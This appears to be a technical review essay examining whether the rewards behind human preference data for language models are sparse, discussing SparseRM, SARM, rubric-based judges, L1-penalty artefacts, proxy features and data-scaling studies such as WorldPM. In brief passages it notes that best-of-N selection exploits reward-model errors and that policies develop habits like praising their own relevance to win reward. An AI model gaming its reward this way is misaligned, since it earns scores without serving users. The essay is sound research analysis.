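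*SparseRM* starts with an autoencoder that others had trained on a language model's hidden layer. It compares how often each feature is active in preferred and rejected responses, then keeps the 128 features most skewed towards preferred responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. For each response, it measures how far the hidden state points along each feature's direction, and a small network turns the resulting 256 numbers into a score.

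The training sets contain about 1,000 labelled comparisons for each of three tasks: truthfulness, safety and resistance to adversarial prompts. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, *SparseRM* was the most accurate reward model tested on truthfulness and beat most of the others on the other two tasks.

That is a good result for 1,000 comparisons, but it doesn't show that the reward has 256 features or fewer. The small network has 512 hidden units, so its first layer alone has about 131,000 weights, and it can combine the 256 inputs in complicated ways. Each task also has its own selection of features and its own network. The experiments support sparsity within a narrow task, but they don't show how many features a single reward model for all three would need.

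Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use far more features. Their model, SARM, has 16 times as many features as the language model's hidden layer has coordinates. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 4,096 coordinates, that makes 65,536 features. For any one response, 192 of them are active, and the reward is their weighted sum. For example, a feature that responds to calculations and programming has a positive weight, and one that responds to harmful advice has a negative weight.

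| Reward model | Features it can use | Active at once | Labelled comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SparseRM* | 256 | All 256 | About 1,000 per task |
| SARM | 65,536 | 192 per response | About 80,000 |

SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test that covers factuality, mathematics, safety and other skills. A conventional reward model from Skywork, which also developed SARM's training data, scored 71.8 with nearly twice as many parameters. Replacing the autoencoder's encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered SARM's score to 68.4, so the learned features help.

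These results show that a reward model can use sparse activations without losing accuracy. They aren't evidence that the reward has few non-zero weights, because Zhang and colleagues put no penalty on the weights and any of the 65,536 features can affect the score of some response. A single comparison could involve up to 384 features if the two responses had none in common. SARM's design is consistent with a reward that uses a small share of its features for each response but a great many across all responses.

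### Dimensions named in advance

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) name the features first and then look for them in the embeddings, instead of finding features in the responses and naming them afterwards. They show a language model pairs of options and ask why someone might choose each one. The model condenses its reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions and judges which option in a pair has more of each. A regression then finds the direction in the embeddings that best matches each dimension.

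In one study, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films, making 20 choices each. A reward restricted to ten named dimensions per domain predicted choices more accurately than one restricted to ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. It also did better than a reward restricted to ten principal components on dilemmas and about as well on films, though principal components capture more of the variation between options.

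With only 20 choices per person, any method has to limit what it learns. The experiment shows that considerations people can name are a good first choice. Its main comparisons are all between rewards with ten dimensions, so they don't measure how much the other 4,086 dimensions of the embedding would add with more data.

For language model responses, Wojtowicz and colleagues measured only how much of the variation the dimensions cover. Fifteen dimensions, including conciseness, structure, clarity and depth, covered 6.2% of the variance in embedding differences, compared with 14.6% to 17.2% for dilemmas, films and wines. The 6.2% is weak evidence for a dense reward because it measures differences between responses, not preferences. The researchers also paired responses at random from the whole collection, so much of the variance probably comes from differences in topic, which rarely matter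 when someone chooses between two answers to the same question.

### How many criteria experts write down

Rubrics provide another way to count the features that explain preferences. A rubric lists weighted criteria for a good answer to one prompt, and a language model checks which criteria a response meets. For a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, one criterion might award nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky.

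Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, collected two sets of human-written rubrics. The rubrics average 10.4 criteria for everyday prompts and 18.0 for expert questions in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. People who think carefully about what makes a good answer to a single prompt therefore list many more considerations than the phone buyer's three, but far fewer than the 2,048 coordinates of a small model's hidden layer.

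The 1,500 everyday training prompts have 15,528 criteria in total. Many of these will overlap in substance, since a criterion that requires the right pruning season and one that requires the right chemical reaction both require correctness. The density of the combined reward depends on whether one counts such criteria as one feature or two.

Counting criteria has biases in both directions. Annotators were told to write criteria that each check one thing, so they split considerations that someone else might have treated as one. A criterion also affects a comparison only if one response meets it and the other doesn't. Two good answers to an expert question might both meet 15 of the 18 criteria and differ on the other three.

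The rubrics are incomplete, however. Rezaei and colleagues compare responses during policy training to add about eight criteria per prompt, which improved results by up to 8% over the original rubrics alone. Some of the new criteria penalise bad habits that appear only during training and are hard to anticipate, such as a response praising its own relevance. Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error from missing criteria is at most proportional to the sum of their absolute weights, where error is how far a training step departs from the one the full rubric would produce. Under this bound, many small omissions could together cause as much error as one large one.

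*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tests how the length of a rubric affects a model's accuracy in predicting which of two images people prefer. A vision-language model writes criteria that explain people's choices, and a model then uses the combined list to judge new pairs. The lists raised the judging models' agreement with people by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points across four benchmarks, and accuracy kept improving as the lists grew longer.

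The steady improvement counts against a reward with one or two dominant features, at least for images. It fits both a sparse reward with ten features and a dense one with hundreds, because in either case accuracy would rise until the list included the features that matter. Some of the gain may also come from judges applying the same standards more consistently, rather than from the list covering more of what people value. Without a rubric, the judges' answers depended heavily on which image came first, and rubrics built from human choices reduced this bias by about two thirds.

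## Whether a sparse learned reward shows that the true reward is sparse

With 800 comparisons, the L1-penalized reward that Yao and colleagues fitted to a frozen language model used about 4.5% of the hidden coordinates and predicted choices better than an unpenalized reward that could use them all. This may be because people's choices depend on a short list of features, but a learned reward can also be sparse because of how someone wrote the feature list, how the penalty works, how similar the compared responses were, or how annotators judged them.

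### The same reward in other coordinates

Take a reward that gives each of d features a weight of 1, which is as dense as a reward can be. Now describe every response by a new set of features. The first is u = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d)/√d, and the other d − 1 are at right angles to it and to one another. Then

r(x) = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d = √d · u

One feature now has a weight of √d and all the others have zero weight. The two versions give every response the same reward, so they predict the same choices. A rotation like this exists for any linear reward, because we can always point the first axis along θ. Saying that a reward is sparse in some set of features therefore tells us nothing about it. As Giannone and colleagues pointed out, the claim is informative only if the features are chosen in advance, which here means before anyone looks at the votes.

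The saving in comparisons depends on the same condition. If every answer is right, picking one feature from a list of 2,048 takes 11 yes-or-no answers. Without a list, the developer has to find a direction in a 2,048-dimensional space, which has room for at least 10^127 directions that are all at least 60 degrees apart. Telling those apart takes more than 420 answers, even if every answer is right. A developer who uses the comparisons to find a rotation that makes the reward sparse therefore doesn't get the saving.

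A much smaller change than a rotation, such as choosing a different default category, can also change how many weights are non-zero. Suppose responses come as prose, lists or tables, and people like lists and tables equally and prose slightly less. If prose is the default, the reward needs two non-zero weights, one for lists and one for tables, but if tables are the default, it needs only one, for prose. An unpenalized fit makes the same predictions either way, but the L1 penalty is twice as large when prose is the default.

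*The Fragility of Sparsity* (2023) measures this effect in regressions that use sparsity to choose control variables. Encoding the same categories differently could move the estimate by more than 0.9 standard errors in every regression. Shifting the variables' zero point before computing their powers could move it by more than 1.7 standard errors, and in two cases the estimate changed sign. *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) quotes a standard warning that the L1 penalty works poorly when the truth is "not sparse in the chosen bases".

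The problem is most serious under full fine-tuning, where the network's features can change to suit an L1 penalty on the last layer. For a weight vector of Euclidean length 1, the sum of absolute weights is 1 if one coordinate has all the weight and about 45 if 2,048 coordinates share it equally. Rotating the last hidden layer could therefore cut the penalty by a factor of up to 45 without changing any predictions. Doubling the features and halving the weights would also reduce the penalty. It is unclear how much of this happened in the experiments of Yao and colleagues, who made one pass over the data at a low learning rate. But zero weights in such a model would be weak evidence about people's preferences, because training also shapes the coordinates.

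The frozen-backbone runs avoid this problem because pretraining fixed the coordinates before anyone gave preferences. A useful check would be to randomly rotate the frozen features and refit the reward. With a squared penalty, the rotation would not change the predictions. If the L1 penalty also did as well as before, its advantage would have little to do with sparsity in the original coordinates.

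Features from a sparse autoencoder pass this test if the autoencoder learned them without votes, as in the work of Movva and colleagues. Using votes afterwards to select among those features is fine, because the log(d/k) term accounts for that search. But an autoencoder of a different size, or one trained on other responses, may produce a different list of features and so a different k.

People who expect sparse rewards can reasonably reply that nobody proposes arbitrary rotations. Most people would list length, correctness and refusal as features before seeing any votes. If a handful of such features predicted choices as well as the best reward model, that would be a real discovery about preferences. But it wouldn't show that the reward is sparse in the 2,048 coordinates of a hidden layer, where sparsity would have to hold for the theorems to imply that reward learning needs less preference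 data.

### Zeros that the penalty creates

The strength of the L1 penalty, β, sets how much evidence a feature needs to get a non-zero weight. In the frozen-backbone runs of Yao and colleagues, β was 0.5/√n, so it fell from about 0.018 with 800 comparisons to 0.009 with 3,200, and a feature needed half as much evidence to enter the larger fit. The share of non-zero weights rose by about two thirds, as one would expect if many features had small weights and the weaker penalty allowed more of them into the fit.

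The reported increases could come from a reward with no zero weights, such as one that follows the earlier power law, in which the jth largest weight is proportional to j^(−a). If the features are independent, halving the bar multiplies the number of features above it by 2^(1/a), and the increases correspond to an a of about 1.3. But a reward with exactly 200 non-zero weights of varying size could produce the same increases if 800 comparisons were too few to reveal most of them, so results from two sample sizes can't distinguish these cases.

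The level of the sparsity ratio is even harder to interpret than its rise, because chance could account for much of the starting level. Chance correlations shrink at the same rate as β, so roughly the same number of irrelevant features should get through at every sample size, and chance can't easily explain the rise. The number depends on the scale of the features. If the features are independent and typically differ by 0.5 between compared responses, about 4.5% would get through by chance. With a typical difference of 1, about 32% would, and with 0.3, only about 0.1%.

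The lasso also can't select more variables than there are observations (Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman, 2025, *Bad estimation, good prediction*). The same generally holds for the version used with yes-or-no outcomes, so with 800 comparisons and 2,048 features, at least 61% of the weights will be zero no matter how many features people care about.

Bratsberg and colleagues study how a sparse rule can predict well when the truth is dense. In their model, a few hidden factors drive both the outcome and a large number of noisy measurements, as a few biological processes might drive both a disease and thousands of gene readings. The best linear rule spreads its weight over many measurements, because averaging them cancels some of the noise. In simulations with three factors and 100 observations, the lasso's prediction error fell as they increased the number of measurements to 10,000, while the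 error in its weights rose.

They also found non-overlapping sets of variables that predicted about equally well, both in simulations and in a breast cancer dataset. An earlier study they cite had found several different sets of 70 genes that predicted survival equally well in one group of patients. An investigator who saw only one of those sets could easily have mistaken it for the list of genes that matter.

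The same thing could happen with responses. Careful answers tend to be longer, more detailed, better organised and more often correct, and each hidden coordinate may partly reflect all of these qualities. The analogy isn't exact, because Bratsberg and colleagues predict a number rather than a choice, and because nobody knows whether a few factors also dominate the differences between responses.

Psychologists have known a simpler version of the problem for decades. In 1979 Robyn Dawes showed that linear rules with equal weights, or even random weights with the right signs, often predict about as well as rules with carefully fitted weights. This is the flat-maximum effect, in which large changes to the weights near the best ones make little difference to accuracy.

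Five features are enough to see it. Suppose they all have a weight of 1 and vary by the same amount, and that the correlation between any two is 0.5. A reward that uses only two of them captures

(2 + 4)² / (3 × 15) = 80%

of the variance in true reward differences. Here 2 + 4 is the covariance between the two-feature reward and the full one, while 3 and 15 are their variances. The two rewards rank only about 15% of pairs differently. As in the earlier calculation about missing features, losing a fifth of the variance costs only about two percentage points of accuracy. Any of the ten possible pairs of features would do equally well, including pairs with no feature in common. An L1 penalty would settle on one subset largely because of accidents in the sample.

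Something similar happens with real preference data. Eldagla and colleagues fit a model to each of two half-samples, and the weights differed widely while the scores nearly agreed.

A sparse reward can still be a reasonable choice. With far more features than comparisons, there is little hope of estimating a dense weight vector accurately, and Bratsberg and colleagues conclude that one might as well use a sparse predictor. Statisticians call this the "bet on sparsity". It is a reason to use a sparse model even if one doubts that the true reward is sparse, so the model's success is little evidence that it is. The advantage may also disappear with more data. *Collaborative Filtering via High-Dimensional Regression* (2019) reports about equal accuracy for sparse and dense models on recommendation data, and suggests that there was already enough data to make the sparsity constraint unnecessary.

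A dense learned reward doesn't show that the true reward is dense, either. A squared penalty will normally leave all 2,048 weights non-zero even if one feature determines every choice. The method of Giannone and colleagues allows for both sparse and dense rewards, but it also starts from assumptions about how weights are distributed. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* (2020) examines how sensitive their conclusion is to those assumptions.

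### Features that never differed

The comparisons also usually leave out some of what people care about, which is a separate problem from the first two. Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences, which concern features that differ between the two responses in a pair, from expressed preferences, which concern features that predict the votes. If both responses to every question about grief are secular, we can't learn from any number of votes whether someone would have wanted a religious one. An L1 penalty will set the weight on that feature to zero, and we can't tell that zero from the zero for a feature that varied between responses but didn't affect the votes.

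The features that a learned reward gives weight to can depend on which responses people compared. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the responses were generated differently. PRISM's came from 21 language models, each sampled independently with a fair amount of randomness. Community Alignment's came from one model asked to write several responses that "represent diverse values". Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. Community Alignment's differ more in substance, such as whether they bring up social justice, offer practical steps or a change of mindset, or take an optimistic or critical view. A reward fitted to PRISM could put a large weight on refusing to answer and none on social justice simply because of how PRISM's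 responses differ.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), who built Community Alignment, were looking for this problem. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, they surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four responses each, three of which the researchers had chosen to represent different values. They focused on two dimensions from the World Values Survey, secular and rational versus traditional values, and self-expression versus survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security.

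In every country, many people fell on each side of both dimensions, but the 21 language models' English responses were almost all secular and favoured self-expression. The range of those responses matched only 41% of people's scores. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese. Four responses sampled from the same model for the same prompt included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, and one that favoured survival values 30% of the time. Increasing the randomness of sampling didn't reliably help, since it varies the words more than the values. Asking for diverse responses raised the two figures to 60% and 53%.

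Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could learn these values from comparisons. They took PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o pick the response in each pair that leaned further toward a given value, so that value alone decided every label. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses still beat the model before fine-tuning only about half the time when judged on that value. The win rate rose to between about 70% and 90% when the responses came from a single model prompted to give diverse answers.

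GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, and it agreed with hand labels only 86% of the time on one dimension and 78% on the other. But the same judge was used for every version of the dataset, so its errors don't readily explain the gap between versions. In this experiment, a preference decided every vote but barely showed up in the trained model.

An L1 penalty makes this worse for features that differ only occasionally between the two responses. Suppose a yes-or-no feature differs in m of n pairs, and the other features favour neither response in those pairs. Even if every vote goes the same way, moving the feature's weight away from zero improves the average fit by at most m/(2n) per unit. With β at 0.5/√n, the weight stays at zero whenever m is less than √n. With 800 comparisons, a feature that differed in 28 pairs would get no weight even if all 28 votes went to the response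 that had it. Coin flips would produce that result about once in 268 million tries. A feature on a larger numerical scale would get a nonzero weight more easily, which is another way the coding affects the result.

To predict votes on pairs similar to those a model already produces, a reward can leave out any feature that never varies among the model's responses. But sparsity in this sense depends on both the people and the response generator, and a lack of variation can only make the true reward look sparser than it is. Developers can at least check which features vary before paying for votes, because the method of Movva and colleagues lists the differences between responses without using labels.

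### Shortcuts and stand-ins

A feature can also get a large weight without being what people value. Annotators judging hundreds of long answers may go by what they can see at a glance, such as formatting. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers a response's chance of winning by 48 percentage points, after controlling for length. Without that control, features that resemble length also show up among the preferences.

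These results don't prove that annotators were taking a shortcut, since lists may be easier to use or may tend to contain the practical steps people wanted.

Another result from Community Alignment shows that a feature's weight can be misleading. Responses that emphasise sustainability lose 34 percentage points, although about 75% of annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was mostly beside the point in those conversations, so the feature seems to have been a proxy for irrelevance. A reward model that learned to penalise sustainability could then give a low score to a good answer for someone who had asked about it. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that their features cause people's choices.

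Stand-ins can make a dense reward look sparse, as when one weight on length replaces separate weights on examples, caveats and detail. They can also make a sparse reward look dense, because if people care only about correctness and no coordinate measures it exactly, a good fit will use dozens of coordinates that are each weakly correlated with it. When two features always occur together, the L1 penalty favours the one on the larger numerical scale, because it needs a smaller weight to produce the same reward difference.

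*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tests reward learning in a setting where the right answer is known. A simulated robot arm faces two cubes, and the preferred behaviour is always to handle the larger one. In training, colour also identifies the larger cube, which is always red when the task is to pick up a cube and always blue when the task is to place one in a bin. The researchers then swap the colours and test whether the reward model still gives a higher reward for handling the larger cube.

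Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a reason to each comparison, here "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space that represents the robot's behaviour. The method splits each representation into a part along that direction and a remainder. It trains the first part to predict the choice and pushes the remainder to give both behaviours the same reward. The ordinary model in the table learns from the choices alone. The figures are accuracies after the colour swap.

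| Comparisons per task | Pick up, choices only | Pick up, ReCouPLe | Place in bin, choices only | Place in bin, ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 74.7% |
| 500 | 62.7% | 82.0% | 76.0% | 84.7% |
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| 2,000 | 69.3% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 92.0% |

Hwang and colleagues say the ordinary model soon stops improving, because more comparisons with the same flaw reinforce its reliance on colour. That slightly overstates the result on the picking task, where ten times as much data raised accuracy by 12 points. But the ordinary model with 2,000 comparisons was still less accurate than ReCouPLe with 200. On the placing task, it did worse with 2,000 comparisons than with 1,000. With the colours it had seen in training, the ordinary model scored 95% on picking and 100% on placing at 1,000 comparisons, so a standard held-out test would have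 shown almost no sign of its reliance on colour.

The failure was worse when the models worked from camera images. The ordinary model scored 87% on picking with the familiar colours and 17% with the colours swapped. Random guessing would score 50%, so the 17% suggests that the model was mostly choosing by colour.

The reasons didn't help automatically. Another method that used the same reasons without splitting the representation reached 62% on picking with 1,000 comparisons, and a looser version of ReCouPLe reached 63%. The version in the table still scored 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason.

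A program generated all the choices and reasons in these experiments, and every reason was correct, whereas people often can't say accurately why they preferred an answer. The experiments also don't use an L1 penalty. They are still relevant to sparsity because a reward based only on colour and a reward based only on size each have one non-zero weight. A sparse estimate here would have picked the wrong feature even though it had the right number of features. Researchers could run a similar experiment on text datasets, since annotators explained their choice in 44% of Community Alignment's comparisons.

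### Tests that could separate the explanations

One test is to fit the penalized reward to many random halves of the data and check whether the same features are selected each time. Two random sets of 92 features out of 2,048 would share about four on average. If 70 or 80 recurred every time, the selection would be unlikely to be due to noise. A low overlap is more ambiguous, because the penalty may be switching between near-duplicates of a few important features. It would help to group highly correlated features beforehand, without using the votes, and then count how often each group recurs. Stability wouldn't rule out a shortcut, because a shortcut like the colour of the cube would also be selected every time.

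A second test is to keep adding comparisons, with β still set to 0.5/√n, and track the number of selected features. If the growth that Yao and colleagues saw between 800 and 3,200 comparisons continued at the same rate, about 12.5% of the weights would be non-zero at 12,800 comparisons. With all 76,300 comparisons in rm-static, about 24% would be, or nearly 500 features. If the true reward used only 200 features, the count should level off long before that, at 200 plus a roughly constant number of chance selections. The data for this test already exist, and fitting only the last layer takes little compute. The added prompts and responses would have to be of the same kind as the earlier ones, because new kinds could bring in new features. Features that only correlate with the ones the reward uses could also keep the count rising, so a plateau would be stronger evidence for a sparse reward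 than continued growth would be against it.

Neither test can detect preferences that the responses never gave people a chance to express. Detecting those requires checking whether the selected features predict votes on new kinds of responses. Existing datasets suggest that many wouldn't. Movva and colleagues found other features, besides flippant jokes, that help a response in one dataset and hurt it in another. LMArena's voters strongly favour an informal tone, while PRISM's participants dislike it more than any other feature in the comparison. Reddit users favour a critical stance, which Community Alignment's annotators mark down. But these datasets differ in their people and prompts as well as their responses.

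A cleaner test would keep the prompts and replace the responses, as Zhang and colleagues did with PRISM, but have the same people vote both times. If the original features kept their weights and few others were needed to fit the new votes, the case for a sparse reward would be much stronger. If the original weights held but many new ones appeared, the first set of responses was probably too similar to reveal the other features. If a weight vanished or changed sign once its feature was no longer correlated with the others, that feature had probably been a proxy for something else.

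## How much preference data reward models need in practice

Researchers can also look for sparsity without inspecting weights, by training reward models on more and more comparisons and measuring how fast they improve. If the data requirement scales with k·log(d/k) rather than d, improvement should level off after far fewer comparisons.

Most published curves plot the loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the response people chose. Even the true reward has some loss, because people are inconsistent. If they pick the better response three times in four, the lowest possible average loss is about 0.56, and more comparisons can only reduce the excess above that. For a maximum-likelihood fit of d weights to fixed features using n comparisons, the excess is about d/(2n) according to standard statistical theory, as long as the test pairs resemble the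 training pairs.

The table gives rough values for 2,048 features. The middle column uses the earlier power law with a = 1. The first two columns assume that the developer already knows which features have the largest weights.

| Comparisons | Excess loss if 92 features matter | If weights fall as 1/j | If all 2,048 matter equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.010 |
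| 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0004 | 0.001 |

Ten times more data cuts the excess loss tenfold whether 92 features matter or all of them do. Those two curves have the same slope and differ only in height, so telling them apart requires a good estimate of the floor. The power law has a shallower slope, but its excess is already tiny at 100,000 comparisons. With 10,000 test pairs, sampling noise in the average loss is about 0.005, although testing two models on the same pairs cancels much of it. In all three cases, a reward model should have almost stopped improving by a million comparisons.

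### Fifteen million forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team trained language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preference pairs, using each pair once. Each pair contained two answers to the same question on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and they treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They measured the loss on three kinds of test.

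| Kind of test | What it contains | Loss as forum data grow |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Well-written answers with planted errors, or answers that miss the question | Falls as a power law at every model size |
| Objective | Mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following, with checkable answers | Falls on all six test sets for the 72B model, on only some for 7B and on none for 1.5B |
| Subjective | Chatbot Arena votes, expert ratings and GPT-4's preferences | Levels off early or rises at every model size |

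A loss that is still falling at 15 million comparisons doesn't fit any column of the first table. Even with 10,000 features, all of them relevant, the excess loss from estimating their weights would be only about 0.0003 by then. Most of the improvement probably comes from training the rest of the network, which changes the features. At about 12.6 million comparisons, the 72B model's training loss dropped suddenly. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences. Estimating the weights of fixed features would normally give a smooth curve, so the drop is some evidence that the features changed, but it comes from a single run. Alternatively, the tests may depend on features that seldom differ between StackExchange answers, so their weights take unusually long to learn.

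The models first learned an easy feature, length. Early in training, they picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was longer, but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. Accuracy then stayed roughly level when the preferred answer was longer and rose with the logarithm of the amount of data when it was shorter, so most of the data went into learning the exceptions to "longer is better". This would happen if the reward had a few large weights and a long tail of small ones, but also if people cared about only length and correctness, and correctness was much harder to judge.

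Wang and colleagues use style to explain the flat subjective curves, which would otherwise look like better evidence for a sparse reward. Their models relied less on length and formatting as training went on, but some of the subjective tests favor both. To check this explanation, they fitted a regression to each subjective test set, predicting which response was preferred from differences in the model's reward, length, lists, headers and bold text. The regression gives every model credit for whatever style can explain, so that the remaining differences between models reflect content.

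Adjusting for style made a large difference on the Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's preferences, and the effect grew with model size and training data, as the style explanation predicts. It also let the 72B model overtake the 7B model, except on GPT-4's preferences. Yet the loss still didn't improve with more data, and Wang and colleagues leave open why. Style explains the results especially poorly for the expert ratings in the HelpSteer2 dataset, where adjusting for it barely changed the loss and more forum data didn't help either.

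The models could still improve. The next table shows how accurately the 72B model predicted Chatbot Arena votes after further training on other preference datasets, with and without training on the forum data first. The accuracies include the style adjustment.

| Further training on | Comparisons | Without forum data | With forum data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 65.1% | 66.9% |
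| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 68.1% | 68.9% |

These datasets differ in more than size, so the rows don't form a clean learning curve, but they do show that the Arena votes contained more for a model to learn. The flat curve is most likely due to forum voters and chatbot users wanting somewhat different things. If so, it is weak evidence for a sparse reward.

The forum data helped most when there was little other data. After forum training, 7,000 comparisons gave better predictions than 100,000 without it. Some of this benefit doesn't depend on the topic. In a smaller experiment with 800,000 pairs from each source, a 7B model trained only on the mathematics site predicted 62.9% of Arena votes, compared with 62.8% for one trained on StackExchange as a whole. If every kind of prompt used separate features, training on votes about mathematics answers should have helped much less in predicting Arena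 votes. But both accuracies are low enough that many preferences could still depend on the topic.

### What ten times more data adds

Nobody knows the true reward behind forum votes, so Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, replaced people with a gold reward model, a large reward model whose scores count as the truth. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to choose one response from each pair written by a smaller language model, then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these choices.

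They then tested each trained model on 128 new prompts with a method called best-of-N. The language model writes N responses, and the reward model keeps the one it scores highest. As N grows, the gold score of the chosen response rises at first, but it can fall later as selection increasingly exploits the smaller model's mistakes. Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest average gain for each amount of data and fitted it with

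peak gain = a + b·√(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons. For the 0.6B model, this explains 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain. A fit with log M explains 99.0%, one with √M explains 80.3% and a straight line explains 57.1%.

Under this formula, each tenfold increase in data adds slightly less than the one before. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from 3.21 to 3.55, and 3 million would raise it to 3.86. The 500-fold increase across the whole experiment raised √(log M) by about 1.02, and another gain of that size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. If the gain depends on log M instead, 150 million would be enough. The tests favour the square root for the two larger models when the labels have no noise. For the smallest model they can't distinguish the two forms, so the forecast is uncertain by a factor of eight.

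The formula assumes that each response's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws is, on average, at most σ√(2·log N) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so no method can use them to gain much more than σ√(2·log(2M)). A second limit, σ√(2K), applies when the policy may drift only a distance K from the starting model.

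This theory does not model features that responses share, so in it a comparison between two responses provides no information about a third. But the experiment used new test prompts, so the trained models could do well only by generalising from other responses. The close fit is therefore good evidence for the formula over this range, but not for the theory's explanation of it.

The curve also doesn't show whether the gold reward is sparse. If a few features determined it and the smaller models could compute them, the gain should have stopped growing once the models ranked responses as the gold model did. It was still growing at 300,000 comparisons. The gold reward may have many small weights, or a 0.6B model may need a lot of data to learn features that a 70B model already has. Some of the gain may also come from new kinds of prompt, because Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons per prompt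 throughout, and their datasets therefore ranged from two prompts to 1,000. Fixing the set of prompts and varying the number of comparisons for each would help to separate these explanations.

### Good judges from 70 or 3,000 comparisons

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) report good results with a tiny fraction of this data. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, they used 70 comparisons to write a rubric that Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model, then uses to judge pairs of responses.

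For each comparison, a language model proposes criteria that would explain the choice. If a judge using those criteria doesn't pick the response people preferred, the method revises them, up to ten times. It then selects a varied set from the criteria collected so far. It turns each criterion into a vector that represents its meaning and looks for the set whose vectors span the largest volume, with a penalty for redundancy. The method processes comparisons in batches of ten and stopped after the seventh because new criteria no longer increased the volume enough to offset the penalty. This left about 60 criteria under five headings.

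The table compares this judge with Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of conventional reward models trained on tens of millions of comparisons. RewardBench 2 is one of the four tests in the average.

| Judge or reward model | Comparisons used to build it | RewardBench 2 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with no rubric | 0 | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with a hand-written prompt | 0 | 78.9% | 82.3% |
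| Qwen3-8B with the learned rubric | 70 | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 78.2% | 82.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, based on Llama-3.1-8B | 40 million | 86.5% | 90.9% |

Xie and colleagues describe using 70 comparisons instead of 26 million as a roughly 370,000-fold reduction in data. But Qwen3-8B with no rubric and no comparisons came within 0.2 points, on average, of the model trained on 26 million. On RewardBench 2, the rubric added 6.5 points, and a prompt handwritten for another benchmark added 4.6. Nearly all of the reduction therefore comes from knowledge already in Qwen3-8B, and the count of 70 leaves out any preference data used to train it.

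The 40-million-comparison model still scores about six points higher than the rubric on average, so large datasets may capture something the rubric misses. But the two Skywork models start from different language models, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of more data.

Xie and colleagues conclude that a small set of criteria governs human preferences. The early stopping is weak evidence for this because it shows only that new criteria had begun to resemble old ones in meaning, and the stopping point depends on how heavily the method penalises redundancy. With broad criteria such as "factually accurate", the judge must also still do most of the evaluation.

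*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate rubric for each pair of responses. A 235B teacher model first analyses both responses, quoting passages to support each point, and then condenses the differences into a few criteria. The researchers discard any rubric that leads a judge to the wrong choice and use the rest to train an 8B model to write rubrics. An unmodified Qwen3-8B then judges responses using the trained model's rubrics.

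The judge averaged 85.6% across three benchmarks with 1,000 training examples and 86.0% with 12,000. When Liu and colleagues also trained the judge, it improved noticeably between 1,000 and 3,000 examples but little after that, even with 20,000.

The same training with rubrics that the teacher wrote in one step, without first analysing the two responses, averaged 79.0%, compared with 85.8% for the full method and 76.4% for a judge with no rubric. Both versions used the same number of comparisons, so what the teacher wrote about each comparison mattered far more than going from 1,000 comparisons to 12,000. Most of the saving in data again comes from existing knowledge, this time from a much larger model.

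The experiments offer some support for sparsity within a single comparison. Liu and colleagues cite Gigerenzer's work for the view that a judgment usually depends on a few salient factors. In an existing rubric dataset, most examples had at least seven criteria. Deleting some of them at random and retraining the reward model changed its accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points, from a baseline of 95.65%. This could be because few criteria matter for any one choice, or because the criteria overlap so much that the remaining ones make up for those deleted. Many criteria could still matter across all prompts, since the rubrics change from pair to pair. For example, when one response ended mid-sentence, the generated rubric included a requirement that the answer not be cut off.

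### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Rubric methods aim to extract more information from each comparison, while active learning aims to select more informative comparisons to label. A common rule is to choose the pair with the largest expected information gain, which is high when plausible reward models make confident but conflicting predictions. If half of the models give response A a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%, the label is expected to provide about 0.53 bits of information about which models are right. If they all give it 50%, the label is pure noise and provides none.

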